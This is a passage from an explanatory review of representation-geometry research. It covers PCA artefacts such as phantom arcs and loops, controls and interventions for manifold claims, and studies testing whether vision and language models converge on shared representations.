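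Mabrok recommends comparing estimates at several scales, since a dimension that changes with the radius suggests that there is no single well-defined manifold. The study makes a rough version of this check by using two estimators. For one model, OPT-1.3B, the estimated dimension peaked at 20.9 using the two nearest neighbours, and at 29.1 using more neighbours, which cover a larger scale. Mabrok attributes the difference to a known bias in small samples, but a change of dimension with scale would also explain it.

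### How PCA draws arcs and loops

PCA can produce a curve from data that contain nothing except an order. For example, take five items and eight features. Item 1 has features 1 to 4, item 2 has features 2 to 5, and so on up to item 5, which has features 5 to 8. Neighbours share three features, items two places apart share two, and the items at the ends share none. If you write each item as a list of eight ones and zeros and apply PCA, the two leading components contain 84 per cent of the variance and give these positions:

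| Item | Leading component | Next component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.38 | 0.62 |
| 2 | −0.85 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.76 |
| 4 | 0.85 | −0.24 |
| 5 | 1.38 | 0.62 |

The five points' positions on the first component follow half a cycle of a cosine wave, and their positions on the second follow a full cycle. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the points lie exactly on a parabola.

In the full space, each step from one item to the next is at right angles to every other step, as in a long random walk. The five items therefore span four dimensions, the most that five points can, though the plot could be misread as showing that they lie on a curve in a plane. Its vertical axis might also be mistaken for a measure of how extreme an item is. Items 1 and 5 have the same height in the plot even though they have no features in common.

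If the order wraps around, as it does for months, the waves come in sine-cosine pairs and the items form a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives such waves mathematically for representations that reflect the statistics of language. A circle of months may therefore show only which months a model treats as similar, not that the model uses the circle to calculate.

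Other fields have had the same problem. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, explain that neighbouring populations tend to be genetically similar, which creates periodic shapes on maps of principal components. Researchers can mistake these shapes for traces of particular migrations. The neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn (2023) describes "phantom oscillations", waves that PCA finds in data that don't oscillate. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, conclude that the most intuitive reading of such a plot can be wrong.

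In all six models in Mabrok's study, a method related to PCA arranged the final activations along a parabolic arc. Mabrok interprets the arc as a one-dimensional backbone, but a cloud that is longer in one direction than in the others could produce the same arc, so the pattern may only imitate a manifold.

### Controls and interventions

Shuffling the labels as a control can't rule out this artefact. It tests whether the order in the plot is a coincidence, and the five items would pass because their order is real. A better control is to run the same analysis on artificial data in which similarity falls off at the same rate but there is no other structure. If the arc or loop is just as clear there, the one in the real data is not evidence of anything beyond that falloff. Frichot and colleagues instead built the expected similarity between neighbours into their statistical model to separate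 this effect from other structure.

Looking beyond the first two components also helps. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), which studies a network trained on data about atomic nuclei, explains that phantom oscillations can be recognized because each component has its own frequency and the slower waves explain more of the variance. The network's representations of proton numbers had features that this pattern can't explain, including a separation between even and odd numbers. If similarity only fell off with distance, 20 would be closer to 21 than to 22.

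A successful intervention is stronger evidence than any of these plots. PCA returns components whether or not the model uses them, but moving a point around Mistral 7B's circle of weekdays would not have changed the model's answers if the model didn't use the circle. But a changed answer shows only that the model uses the information. To show that the shape matters, researchers also have to compare movement along the curve with movement off it, as the steering experiments on Llama did.

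### Do different models converge on one geometry?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that different networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even when they are trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. Their evidence was that more capable language models had activations more similar to those of vision models.

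Two networks have no common axes in activation space, so such comparisons use relations between items. The researchers give pictures to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model. *Mutual nearest neighbours* finds the ten items closest to each item in each model and measures how much the two lists overlap. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the two models' full tables of similarities between items.

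Both measures can be above zero by chance. With 1,024 items, unrelated models would share about 1 per cent of their neighbours. The problem is much worse for CKA, because unrelated items are nearly at right angles to one another in a very wide activation space. In both models' tables, each item then resembles itself and little else, so the tables agree. Two sets of noise with 1,024 dimensions and 1,024 items have a CKA of about 0.5. Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers allow 2,304. More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, so their scores could rise without real convergence.

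Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects. They randomly reassigned the captions to the pictures, searched all the layers again for the best match, and repeated this many times. The score that only 5 per cent of the results exceed becomes the new zero:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

where s is the original score and τ is the threshold. A score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, but 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1.

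Gröger and colleagues compared all 204 pairs of 12 language models and 17 vision models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall geometry, and call this the "Aristotelian" hypothesis. However, some of the trend in CKA remains, and the language models come from only three families.

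*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two differences. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds each model's *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items, and counts how many links two models' trees share. The overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs and generally increased with capability.

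This measure is partly local, because the tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, and such links make up at least half of any tree. Some of the 0.968 correlation between the tree scores and the neighbour scores is therefore unavoidable.

The evidence on distances is clearer. You et al. kept the same neighbours and links but gave each a weight that fell as the two models' distances diverged. With the weighting set so that a 10 per cent difference in distance reduced a weight to 0.39, the neighbour score fell to 39 per cent of its original value and the tree score to 35 per cent. The distances may therefore differ only moderately. But as the weighting penalised differences more heavily, the tendency for more capable models to be more similar also weakened.

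Shared neighbours are much weaker evidence of similarity than a shared manifold would be. A loosely coiled wire and a straight one can have the same neighbours at every point, although their shapes and the straight-line distances between their ends differ greatly. Models with the neighbour agreement that survived the correction could therefore still arrange the same items along differently shaped sets.

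Agreement on neighbours also depends on how fine the distinctions between items are. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the overlap drops when the collection grows but the number of neighbours stays fixed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that at least part of this drop is an effect of scale. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a dog may simply be other dogs. Among a million, they may be dogs of the same breed in the same pose, which a caption is unlikely to mention. *Back into Plato's Cave* also found that vision and language models agree on broad categories almost as well as two models of the same type do, but less well on the order of items within a category, which fits this explanation.

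Better captions close only part of this gap. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that newer language models continue the trend towards greater similarity with vision models if the captions are clean and informative, but the similarity is still well below that between models of the same type. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, more detailed captions also increased agreement, but the improvement levelled off well before the longest captions, so missing detail in the text probably isn't the only reason the two kinds of model differ.
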